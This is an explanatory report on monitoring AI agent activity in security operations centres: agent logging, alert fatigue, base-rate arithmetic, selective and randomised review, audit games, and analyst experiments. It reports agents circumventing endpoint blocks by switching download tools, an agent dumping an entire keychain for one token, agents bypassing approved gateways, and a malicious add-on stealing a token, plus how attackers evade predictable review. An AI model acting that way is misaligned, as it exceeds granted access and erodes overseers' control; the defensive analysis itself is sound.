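# Selective monitoring and alert fatigue in security operations for AI agent activity

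## What security teams record about AI agents, and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search internal files. The software around an agent can record nearly every step in a log, which is a stored record of events. An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that searches logs for signs of attack and responds to attacks. A SOC cannot read everything, so it relies on alerts, which are notices that a detection rule or model has flagged an event for someone to check. Very few alerts come from real attacks, and ordinary agent work now adds to the number of alerts.

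One response is to monitor selectively, by choosing which recorded actions or access rights get an alert or a review. Whether that works depends on what the records contain and where they go after the agent finishes.

### The records one task leaves

Suppose a developer with a Windows laptop asks a coding agent to fix the company's invoice page, which shows dates in the wrong time zone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. The model returns a tool call. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

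In the invented task, the model calls tools to search the code, read two files, edit one and run the tests. The tests fail because they need a newer version of Python than the laptop has. The agent downloads an installer from python.org, and the tests pass. The agent then saves the change to the shared code repository and closes the ticket in the company's issue tracker. The developer sees a short message and a finished change, but the task has left six kinds of record.

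| Record | What it holds in this task | Which software writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Which model answered, how long it took, how much text went in and out | The agent |
| Tool call | The file reads, the edit and the test runs, and whether each succeeded | The agent |
| Permission check | A standing rule let the file reads through; the developer clicked "yes" for the tests | The agent |
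| Command on the machine | The test command and the download command, with the program that started each | Endpoint software; the agent too, if an administrator asks for it |
| Network connection | Laptop to model provider, laptop to python.org | Endpoint software, firewall |
| Sign-in | The developer's account opening the repository and the issue tracker | The repository and the tracker |

How much of this reaches the company depends on settings. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes an event export that an administrator has to configure. By default, the export leaves out the text of prompts and commands. The company would learn, for example, that the agent ran a shell command for four seconds and that it succeeded, but not what the command was. Each permission record shows whether a person or a setting made the decision. But once a developer has clicked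 "don't ask again" for a command, later uses of it are recorded as decisions by a setting, so someone reading the log can't tell them from calls that company policy allowed.

Endpoint software, which companies install on laptops and servers to watch for attacks, records much of the rest. In CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026), Elia Zaitsev of the security company CrowdStrike compares it to a flight data recorder. The software stores the programs that run, the files they touch, the connections they make and the commands they start.

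In time order, the records of one run form an agent trace: prompts, tool calls, results and, where the software captures it, the model's reasoning. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide a trace into three layers, which they call surfaces:

- The operational surface holds the agent's method calls, with their arguments, return values and timing.
- The cognitive surface holds the exchange with the model, including any plan or reasoning the model writes out.
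- The contextual surface holds the agent's dealings with outside systems such as web services, databases and file stores.

When the hypothetical agent closes the ticket, the cognitive surface records the model's stated reason, the operational surface records the call to the ticket tool, and the contextual surface records the web request to the issue tracker. The entries share a trace ID, which identifies the run, and each has a span ID for its step. An investigator can therefore trace a web request back to the reasoning that came before it.

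AlSayyad and colleagues present the design of AgentTrace but do not measure how much it helps an investigator. It probably misses some activity, because it captures outside contacts largely by modifying the Python libraries that the agent's own process uses. A download by a separate Windows program, for example, would likely appear only in the endpoint records. Many logging systems capture less than AgentTrace. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, but fewer keep the reasoning or the permissions under which the agent acted.

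### From a record to an investigation

The Python download is the part of the hypothetical task most likely to reach the SOC. Suppose the agent fetched the installer with certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also download files. Attackers also use certutil to download files because it comes with Windows.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study of SOC staff, describes how logs usually become alerts. Collectors feed logs from many machines into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which converts them to a common format. Detection rules then check the converted events for single events or patterns across several. In this case, one rule matches any use of certutil to fetch a file from the web, so the download produces an alert, and the SIEM gives it a priority.

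The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, when an analyst either closes it or escalates it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the common division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts do triage, tier 2 analysts investigate, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats. The tier 1 analyst in this case sees the developer's name, the laptop and the command. If the alert also shows that a coding agent started certutil and that the file came from python.org, the analyst can easily close it. Without those two facts, the analyst has to escalate or guess.

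Analysts investigate an alert by reconstructing the events around it, but they can finish without an answer. The security company Elastic published an account of one such case, which occurred on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Analysts followed up on a web domain with a poor reputation and a cluster of endpoint alerts, and both led to the same Claude Code session. The agent had started programs that logged in to a web application at a temporary public address, opened a tunnel that exposed a service on the laptop to the internet, and installed jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart. Elastic's analysts could put these steps in order, but they could not tell whether a developer was running a private dashboard remotely with an agent's help or something more serious was happening. Their account relies on process, file and network events. The developer's request to the agent, which might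 have settled the question, would be in a different log.

### Four decisions along the way

Before an analyst opens an alert, the company has decided what to record, what to keep, what to alert on and what a person will read. These four decisions are separate but easy to confuse.

Recording is the first step, and later steps can't make up for a missing record. One drawback is the risk to privacy. Anthropic warns that full command text can contain the same sensitive material as the session itself, and advises logging it only where the company has approved the receiving system to hold such material.

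How long session records last depends partly on where they are stored. Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the developer's machine after 30 days by default, though a company that exports events to its own store can keep them longer. CSO Online reports that coding agents can overwrite a session's log when someone replays the session, and it recommends a separate, write-protected store.

Claude Code emits only a raw stream of events and leaves alerting to the company's own systems. A rule can also match an event without alerting anyone. Elastic's "building block" rules work this way, and one of them records the programs that a coding agent starts. Analysts use those matches as background when investigating another alert.

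Even a true alert may never reach a person. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes an automated triage platform that gives each alert a verdict, which is how dangerous the activity looks, and a response, which is to suppress the alert, flag it for follow-up or escalate it to an analyst. No analyst sees a suppressed alert, and the platform suppressed most of the AI-tool alerts that Fishbein examined.

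Exhaustive logging, the recording of every agent action, overloads analysts when the whole record also feeds alerts or review, but not by itself. A company can record and keep everything while alerting on very little, and it will still have the developer's request if investigators need it. Recording less would also reduce the alerts, but investigators would lose evidence.

Several ratios describe how accurate alerts are. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. A rule's detection rate is the share of harmful events that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false-alarm share is the share of alerts that are false. Some papers call it the "false alarm rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate.

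### Why agent records are awkward

Security teams developed their SOC routines for human users and attackers, and these routines suit agents poorly, partly because agents generate far more log events. According to CSO Online, a typical employee generates 50 to 100 log events in two hours and an agent generates 10 to 20 times as many, or roughly 500 to 2,000. The article does not say who measured this, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

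Agents also persist in ways that look hostile. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sophos of activity on its customers' machines, describes a real case of the certutil step in the invented task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer with certutil. Sophos' software blocked it, and one second later the agent tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes after that it ran several more variations, and three seconds later it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program that can fetch files. The software blocked every attempt, though the file was the genuine installer from python.org. Switching methods after a block used to be a fair sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script, but Sophos notes that harmless agents now do it routinely.

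When a developer starts a Claude Code session, Claude Code acts under that developer's account, and the exported events carry the developer's identity. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of the monitoring company Datadog point out in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that a database log may show that an engineer's token opened customer data without showing whether the engineer or an agent used it. Fishbein adds that suspicious activity on a machine without the user's knowledge once usually meant that an attacker had taken over the machine. Analysts now have to establish first whether an agent did it. Giving the agent its own identity helps only if the log also links each action to a person. When Claude works in a shared chat channel under an organisation-wide identity, Anthropic cautions companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who asked for the work.

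Not every agent platform produces logs, according to Hanah-Marie Darley of the security company Geordie AI, quoted in CSO Online. Anthropic offers activity export for Cowork, another of its agent products, only on Team and Enterprise plans and from a certain version of the desktop app onward, so a company gets no such record when an employee uses Cowork on a personal plan. At Datadog, Levine and colleagues found agents that bypassed the gateway for approved traffic and sent requests directly to model providers.

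Existing logs can also miss the event that matters. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for Claude Code that Datadog's researchers reproduced in a controlled test. While Claude Code was still preparing the prompt, the add-on ran a command that read the user's GitHub access token and sent it to the attacker. The model then received the prompt and refused to continue. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would show the refusal, but not that the token had already been sent.

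### Alert fatigue, benign triggers and overexposed access

The idea of alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often, and so seldom for an emergency, that nurses and doctors respond to them more slowly. Alahmadi and colleagues make the same point about security, noting that too many alarms in any system lead to desensitisation and mistrust. Alert fatigue is slower, less accurate or skipped review caused by too many alerts, most of them not attacks. An analyst shows alert fatigue when, after closing thirty certutil alerts from coding agents in a week, they close the next one without checking which program started it.

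Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using three quantities that a SOC could measure: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge to be malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. They define fatigue as emerging when at least one of these passes a limit that the site has set. They call the second quantity the "false positive rate", a term that usually describes the detector's mistakes rather than the analysts'.

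A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched correctly but whose cause was legitimate work. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java. It fires on a machine running one, which the organisation knowingly keeps because an older system needs it. They distinguish this from a false alarm, where no security-related event took place. The certutil alert is also a benign trigger. The rule behind a benign trigger already works as its author intended, so fixing faults in rules will not remove these alerts. Someone has to supply the context that makes the activity acceptable, or decide that it is not acceptable after all.

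Overexposed access means data or permissions that an agent can reach but does not need for its task. Fishbein reports that an agent needed one token from the macOS keychain, where a Mac stores its user's passwords and keys, and wrote the entire keychain to a temporary file to get it. This briefly exposed every secret on the machine, though no attacker was involved. Elastic describes a much narrower keychain read, in which Claude Code fetches only its own credential, and notes that this is documented behaviour. A rule that fires on any keychain access would produce the same alert for both.

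The dump left a trace, but if the agent had read only its one token, no record of its actions would have shown that it could also access all the other secrets. To find excessive access, security teams therefore also need a record of what each agent is permitted to reach. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs often leave out permissions.

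## The arithmetic of rare attacks and limited analyst time

Harmful actions make up a tiny share of what a company's agents do. Even a rule that seldom flags harmless work will therefore produce mostly useless alerts, and analysts will run out of time before they reach the few alerts on harmful actions. The share of useless alerts depends on the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which can also be used to work out when selective monitoring helps. Here, any alert on a harmless action counts as a false positive, including benign triggers.

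### The base-rate argument

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000) explains it with a medical example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

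The same reasoning gives the precision of a detection rule. Suppose that agents take N actions in a day. With base rate b, Nb of these are harmful, and a rule with detection rate d flags Nbd of them. The other N(1 − b) actions are harmless, and with false-positive rate f the rule flags N(1 − b)f of them. Dividing the harmful actions flagged by all actions flagged cancels N and leaves:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

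When b is tiny and f is much larger than bd, precision is approximately bd/f. Halving the false-positive rate then roughly doubles precision, while raising the detection rate from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth. For half of all alerts to be real, f has to be about as small as bd.

Axelsson applied the formula to a hypothetical network of a few dozen computers producing a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 1 in 50,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But if it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision would drop to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that several detectors had false-positive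 rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, but the tests gave little assurance that those detectors would do as well on a working network.

Axelsson expected operators to ignore alarms of such low quality, even when there were few enough to investigate. He relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships, as he had no experiments on security staff to cite. He also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. AI agents fit that prediction if they mainly add harmless work, but the base rate may not fall if they also cause harm of their own at a steady rate per action.

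Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) repeated the calculation with real traffic volumes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day receives about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a rate Erbacher treats as typical, raises about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, checking them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. That figure depends heavily on counting each flagged packet as a separate alert. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector examines whole sessions, and suggests removing duplicate alerts before anyone reads them.

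Erbacher also complains that researchers use "false alarm rate" for at least five different quantities, including the share of attacks missed. Test data can mislead too, because it often contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real network traffic does. A detector with d = 0.9 and f = 0.01 has a precision of 99% when half the test cases are harmful, but 0.09% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

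Monitors for AI agents face the same limit. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for agent runs that fail without an error message, and set it to flag about 10% of successful runs. If 1% of runs failed, only about 9% of flagged runs would be failures, even if the detector caught every failure. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

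### A company with 1,000 agents

A hypothetical company has 1,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day. Of these 500,000 daily actions, 5 are harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. One rule checks every action and flags 90% of the harmful ones (its detection rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

On an average day the rule flags 4.5 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.09%. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate that Erbacher took from earlier research on scheduling analysts, reading all the alerts would take 417 hours. One analyst working eight hours reads 96. If the analyst picks them at random, they can expect to find 96 × 0.0009, or about 0.09, harmful actions a day. That is roughly one every 12 working days, during which the agents carry out about 60.

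The rule classifies 99% of actions correctly, but a rule that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure because it mostly reflects the huge number of harmless events that a detector correctly ignores.

Adding detectors can reduce the number of harmful actions an analyst finds. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models several independent detectors, any of which can raise an alert. Each added detector raises both the combined detection rate and the combined false-positive rate. If the invented company ran three independent rules, each as good as the first, they would together catch 99.9% of harmful actions but raise nearly 15,000 alerts a day. One analyst reading alerts at random would then find about 0.03 harmful actions a day, a third as many as with one rule.

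A stricter threshold can help the analyst find more harmful actions, even though the rule detects fewer. Suppose the company tuned its single rule until it flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, and the detection rate fell to 0.6 as a result. The rule would raise only about 500 alerts, and the same analyst would find nearly 0.6 harmful actions a day, over six times as many as before.

### Alerting only on sensitive resources

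The company can also apply the same rule to fewer actions. Suppose that 2% of actions touch sensitive resources, such as customer records, passwords or payment systems, and that these 10,000 actions include 4 of the 5 harmful ones. The base rate among the sensitive actions is then 1 in 2,500, 40 times the rate among all actions.

The rule now flags 3.6 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones a day, so its precision is about 3.5%. Reading all 104 alerts takes less than nine hours. The analyst who reads 96 of them finds about 3.3 harmful actions a day, up from 0.09.

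In exchange, the company gives up any chance of finding the fifth harmful action through alerts. Under the broad rule, there was a 1.7% chance that this action would trigger an alert and that the analyst would read it. The loss is small on any one day, but alerts will now miss this kind of action every time.

The advantage depends on the invented numbers. The table gives the expected number of harmful actions found each day as those numbers change one at a time.

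| Change to the worked case | Alerts on all actions | Alerts on sensitive actions only |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Sensitive resources hold 1 of the 5 harmful actions | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Sensitive resources hold only 2% of harmful actions | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The rule flags 36% of harmless sensitive actions, and still 1% overall | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The rule flags 1 in 10,000 harmless actions of every kind | 4.5 | 3.6 |
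| The company has 50 analysts | 4.3 | 3.6 |

When analysts have more alerts than they can read, precision is what matters. Narrowing monitoring to sensitive actions therefore helps as long as harm is more common among those actions than among actions in general. If the sensitive 2% of actions held only 2% of the harm, selecting them would be no better than chance, and if they held less, it would be worse. This could happen at a company that labels its resources carelessly, or whose agents do most of their damage through systems that nobody thought sensitive.

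The rule may also fire more often on sensitive work, because that work looks most like an attack. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that can block an agent's actions. In a test on 50 legitimate actions, it blocked none under its default settings and 18, or 36%, under the strictest. Fourteen of the 18 errors came from a classifier that mistook file changes, emails and web requests for malicious instructions. At a 36% error rate, the narrow rule would have almost no advantage. The default result is consistent with the assumed 1%, but 50 actions are too few to establish it, because a true rate of 5% would produce no errors in about 1 in 13 such tests.

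Narrowing also finds less harm than monitoring all actions when analysts have time to spare. If the false-positive rate were below about 1 in 4,300, the analyst could read enough of the alerts on all actions to find more harm than the narrow rule can flag. The same is true at the original false-positive rate if the company employs at least 42 analysts. Few companies would pay for that many, but an automated reviewer that accurately closed most false alerts would have the same effect.

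### Random sampling

The fifth harmful action will stay hidden unless someone sometimes looks outside the sensitive resources. One way to do this is to review a random sample. If each item has a chance s of selection, a single harmful item escapes with probability 1 − s, and all of k harmful items escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − s)^k

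At s = 2%, the chance of sampling at least one harmful item is about 10% if there are 5 and 87% if there are 100. Sampling is therefore much better for noticing an agent that misuses the same access day after day than for catching a single theft of a password file. The analyst who reads 96 of 5,000 alerts is in effect taking about a 2% sample. Sampling 2% of all actions, rather than alerts, would mean reviewing 10,000 actions, which would take over 800 hours at five minutes each.

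A single attack can also produce many alerts or only a few. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, ran recorded attacks through Suricata, an open-source network intrusion detector. A brute-force attack, which guesses passwords repeatedly, set off 1,230 alerts, while an attack on a web application set off 6. In their simulation of a larger network, ordinary traffic produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. If a team read 1,000 alerts at random from a half hour that included both attacks, it would almost certainly see one from the brute-force attack, but would have only about a 6% chance of seeing one from the web attack.

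The formula assumes that each harmful item has an independent chance of selection. If an agent commits all 100 harmful actions in one run, and analysts sample 2% of whole runs instead of 2% of single actions, the chance of catching the agent is 2%, not 87%. Reviewers must also recognise the harm when they see it. If they recognise half of the harmful items they review, the effective sampling rate halves to 1%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 87% to 63%.

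Recognising harm from a single action may be difficult. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 written sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical. In one, someone handling PhD admissions publishes criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks proper, but together they make it easier to favour chosen candidates. People who were shown everything up to the first openly unethical act were good at predicting which sequences would turn out badly. Their average F1 score, which combines precision with detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. Because the sequences are synthetic and half of them end badly, this score is a poor guide to precision in a SOC. But it suggests that a reviewer should see the steps leading up to a sampled action.

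That context takes time to read. If the invented company's agents took 50 actions per run, there would be 10,000 runs a day. An analyst who needed half an hour for each could read 16. If an agent misbehaved once in each of 100 of those runs, the analyst would have about a 15% chance of catching it that day.

The company could combine the two methods by having its analyst read 86 alerts on sensitive actions and 10 random alerts on everything else. The analyst would then find 3.0 harmful actions a day instead of 3.3. The ten random alerts would catch an isolated harmful act only about once every 545 working days. But if an agent set off 100 alerts a day by misusing an ordinary resource, the analyst would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them on the first day and an 86% chance within ten days.

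### When attackers know the rule

The worked case assumes that the location of harmful actions is fixed. But an attacker who learns that the company reviews only sensitive resources can act elsewhere, and the analyst would then find nothing while still reading 96 false alerts a day. In *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017) warn that an attacker who works out that a SOC examines only alerts from its most valuable systems can escape detection indefinitely by staying on the others.

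Audit games are mathematical models of this contest. In the version that Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, introduced, a defender has several targets to protect but can audit only one. The defender first commits to a probability of auditing each target. The attacker learns these probabilities and chooses the target with the best expected return. If the defender audits target i with probability pᵢ and fines a caught attacker x, the attacker expects:

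pᵢ × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payoff if not audited)

The defender chooses the probabilities and the fine knowing that the attacker will respond this way. Heavy fines also have a drawback, which Blocki and colleagues illustrate with a hospital where fear of punishment makes staff less productive. They assume the attacker knows the probabilities, since a sound audit method, like a sound cipher, should work even when its workings are public.

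An invented example shows why randomising helps. Each day, an analyst has time to check only one of two targets, the customer database or the source code. An attacker gains 10 from the database or 4 from the source code if nobody checks that target, and loses 5 if caught at either. If the analyst always checks the more valuable database, the attacker takes the source code and gains 4 every time.

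Now suppose the analyst checks the database with probability p and the source code otherwise. The attacker expects 10(1 − p) − 5p from the database and 4p − 5(1 − p) from the source code. These are equal when p = 0.625, and each target is then worth only 0.625 to the attacker. Knowing p doesn't help, because the attacker still can't tell what the analyst will check today. If the attacker lost 7 instead of 5 when caught, the analyst could choose a p that gave the attacker an expected loss on both targets, and a rational attacker would not attack.

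Later models are closer to how a real audit team works. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends the approach to auditing many different people at once.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to staff access to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The auditor picks an order of alert types at random, using fixed probabilities, and checks alerts in that order, with a time limit for each type. In the simulation, all potential attackers gave up once the auditor could check 90 alerts, fewer than a quarter of the average total. A predictable order that put the most valuable violations first did very poorly. Yan and colleagues made up the gains and penalties, so the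 hospital can't conclude that checking a quarter of its alerts would deter real staff.

How the defender randomises matters a good deal. Schlenker and colleagues compared three policies in games where the defender's loss from an undetected attack ranged from 1 to 10. With four types of alert, the average loss was 7.5 when they optimised the probabilities, 9.1 when analysts always took the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems, and 9.7 when they assigned analysts at random. In Tong and colleagues' intrusion test, by contrast, spreading analysts' time evenly over alert types worked better than following Suricata's built-in priorities, and their optimised policy did 50% better still.

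The volume of alerts probably explains much of Suricata's poor result. Two of its top-priority alert types together produced about 48,000 false alerts every half hour. A team with time for 1,000 would never reach the lower-priority alerts from a port scan or a web attack. Optimising for a single period can also make results worse. When Tong and colleagues tested two earlier game-theoretic methods on credit card fraud, both sometimes did worse than spreading time evenly, because attackers could adapt from one period to the next.

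These models suit an insider who misuses an agent, or an outsider who takes control of one, because such people can study the company's rules. They don't suit the agent that copied a whole keychain to get one token, since it wasn't choosing its actions to avoid review. A predictable rule does no harm for such accidents, and analysts should look where accidents are most likely and would do the most damage. A company that faces both problems has reason to spend most of its review time on sensitive resources and the rest on a changing selection of other activity.

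### Grouped alerts, review time and analyst accuracy

The precision formula gives the right average even when events are not independent, but individual days can differ widely from it. If an update led all 1,000 agents to download the same file one morning, a single rule could raise 1,000 alerts within minutes. Repetition can also save work. Yan and colleagues examined 48.6 million record accesses and found that 79.5% were repeats, in which an employee reopened the same patient's record on the same day.

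Suppose the invented company's false alerts came in groups of ten with a common cause, and the analyst could close each group with one decision. The 5,000 alerts would become about 500 decisions, and the analyst would find about 0.86 harmful actions a day without excluding any resource. That's well short of the 3.3 from narrowing, though the company could do both. However, an attack that closely resembles routine work could end up in a harmless group, and the analyst would close it with the rest.

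Five minutes per alert is also a simplification. For alerts on sensitive resources, the analyst may need to call the developer or read the agent trace carefully. If each took 20 minutes, the analyst would read only 24 a day and find about 0.8 harmful actions, still almost ten times as many as with broad alerting. The advantage would disappear only if each sensitive alert took more than three hours. Schlenker and colleagues let review times vary by alert and by analyst, and proved that finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their approximate method came within 1% of a fuller search on small problems.

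The worked case also assumes that analysts recognise every harmful action in the alerts they read. Aljumaily and colleagues instead simulate analysts who correctly identify 90% of the attacks they review. As the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the share of attacks detected falls from 97% to 89%. This happens because software acts automatically on every alert that no analyst reads, so reviewing an alert about a real attack can only cancel a correct response. Under that policy, the invented company would stop about 5,000 harmless actions a day to prevent four or five harmful ones. In a SOC where unread alerts trigger no action, even imperfect analysts will find more attacks by reading more alerts.

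Aljumaily and colleagues assume that analyst accuracy stays constant but acknowledge that fatigue could lower it. If accuracy falls as false alerts accumulate, broad alerting does worse than the worked example implies. Suppose the analyst recognised 90% of the harmful actions in the short queue of 104 alerts, but only half of those in the queue of 5,000. The analyst would then find, on average, 3.0 harmful actions a day with narrow alerting and 0.04 with broad alerting.

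## Controlled experiments with people who review alerts

If a long run of false alerts makes analysts worse at recognising real attacks, narrow alerting has an advantage besides saving time. Several researchers have tested this by giving people simulated alerts, emails or network events and varying how many were attacks. Their results conflict, probably because attacks were much rarer in some experiments than in others. Later experiments gave reviewers an AI assistant, which helped them overall, but they were far more likely to miss an attack when the assistant wrongly labelled it harmless.

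### Judging alerts when most are false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 52 volunteers to act as junior analysts. They recruited the volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing students' email lists, two security courses and the IT security office. Each volunteer judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two cities in less time than anyone would need to travel between them. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other.

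*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) modelled its alerts on real ones from the university. In a typical true alert, both logins came through ordinary internet providers, which suggested that someone was physically present in each city. The false alerts had innocent causes, such as a virtual private network (VPN), a cloud server or a phone that briefly connected through its home country. Most were therefore benign triggers, and a written playbook gave participants the context they needed to dismiss them. Participants practised on five alerts, then worked at their own pace, choosing whether to escalate or dismiss each alert. Nobody told them how many alerts were false or whether their answers were right.

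Layman and Roden excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 51 participants. The median participant caught 83% of the true alerts in the group with a 50% false alarm rate and 86% in the group with an 86% false alarm rate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the median precision of their escalations was 0.80 in the 50% group and 0.33 in the 86% group. The 86% group also took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4.

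Most of the fall in precision comes from the 86% group seeing far fewer true alerts. With equal numbers of true and false alerts, a precision of 0.80 means four correct escalations for every mistaken one. If the 86% group had been exactly as good at telling true alerts from false ones, it would have made 4 × 7/43, or 0.65, correct escalations for every mistaken one, because it saw 7 true alerts and 43 false ones. That is a precision of 0.39. The group's actual precision was close to this, with a median of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42.

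The average scores also suggest that people in the 86% group were no worse at dismissing false alerts. Those averages imply that they escalated about 23% of the false alerts they saw, compared with about 28% in the 50% group. Layman and Roden offer two other explanations for the lower precision. The 50% group may have learned better which alerts to dismiss, or the 86% group may have escalated doubtful cases to be safe, as one participant reported doing. Both are plausible, but the 86% group's higher share of false alerts already accounts for nearly all of the difference. In a real SOC, the mistaken escalations would take up tier 2 analysts' time whatever their cause.

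The extra time is harder to explain. Participants spent an average of 15.6 seconds per alert in the 50% group and 21.4 seconds in the 86% group. The mix of alerts could explain this difference only if false alerts took about three times as long to judge as true ones, and Layman and Roden did not compare those times. They suggest that people who see few true alerts are slower to learn what one looks like, or that people check more carefully when a system seems unreliable.

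Both groups caught similar shares of attacks, but this is weak evidence that false alerts do no harm. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven true alerts, so a single miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points. The means differ more than the medians, with the 50% group catching a mean of 78% of true alerts and the 86% group 69%. Individual scores varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of more false alerts runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 21. Everyone in a group also judged the same alerts, so one or two unusually hard ones among the seven could have lowered the 86% group's average.

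### Missing attacks because they are rare

People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with a simulated clerical job in which each participant handled 300 emails containing personal information. Each person received 60, 15 or 3 attacks (20%, 5% or 1% of the emails). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

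Sawyer and Hancock call it a paradox of automation that a better filter leaves fewer attacks for a person to find, which makes the person more likely to miss the ones that get through. They add that an attacker could exploit this by keeping attacks rare.

These results are compatible with Layman and Roden's. Even in the 86% group, 14% of the alerts were true, so attacks were nearly three times as common as in Sawyer and Hancock's 5% condition. Layman and Roden suggest that people's ability to spot attacks may suffer only when attacks are very rare. In the invented company with 1,000 agents, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts are for harmful actions when all actions are monitored, compared with about 1 in 28 when only sensitive actions are. If the prevalence effect carries over to SOC alerts, monitoring only sensitive actions would make the analyst better at recognising attacks and leave fewer alerts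 to read. But no experiment here used attacks as rare as 1 in 1,000, and the logarithmic curve can't be extended indefinitely.

How often people see threats in training may also affect how many they catch later. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 38 people on lists of network events. An event was a threat if someone outside the company had started it and an alert accompanied it, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. After each list they learned how many threats they had caught or missed, but not which ones. Threats made up 12% of the training events for one group and 52% for the other. Both groups then took the same test, in which 32% of the events were threats. The group that had trained with fewer threats caught 37% of the threats in the test, while the other group caught 81%. The two groups did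 not differ significantly in how often they flagged harmless events.

Participants' written explanations suggest why. Those who trained with few threats often relied on an unreliable clue, whether the word "malicious" appeared in an event's description, and tended to overlook the alerts. Pay may also have contributed, because people who saw few threats had less reason to look for the real pattern. Participants gained a cent for each correct answer in training and lost a cent for each wrong one, so someone who never flagged anything would have earned 19 cents from a list with 3 threats in 25 events but lost a cent on a list with 13.

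Layman and Roden removed most of this problem by giving participants a playbook that described in advance how true and false alerts differed. SOC analysts are somewhere in between. A tier 1 analyst usually has written procedures for familiar attacks, but probably has none for distinguishing an AI agent's odd behaviour from an intruder's, and may rarely see a confirmed case to learn from. Dutt and colleagues recommend training analysts on scenarios with many threats, even though real threats are rare.

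Speed is another likely reason for the different results. In Dutt and colleagues' task, a new event appeared every four seconds, while Layman and Roden set no time limit. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer found that performance in a simulated cyber-defence task fell when signals were rarer and when events came faster. Layman and Roden's 86% group may have made up for uncertainty by checking longer, which an analyst with 5,000 alerts waiting can't do.

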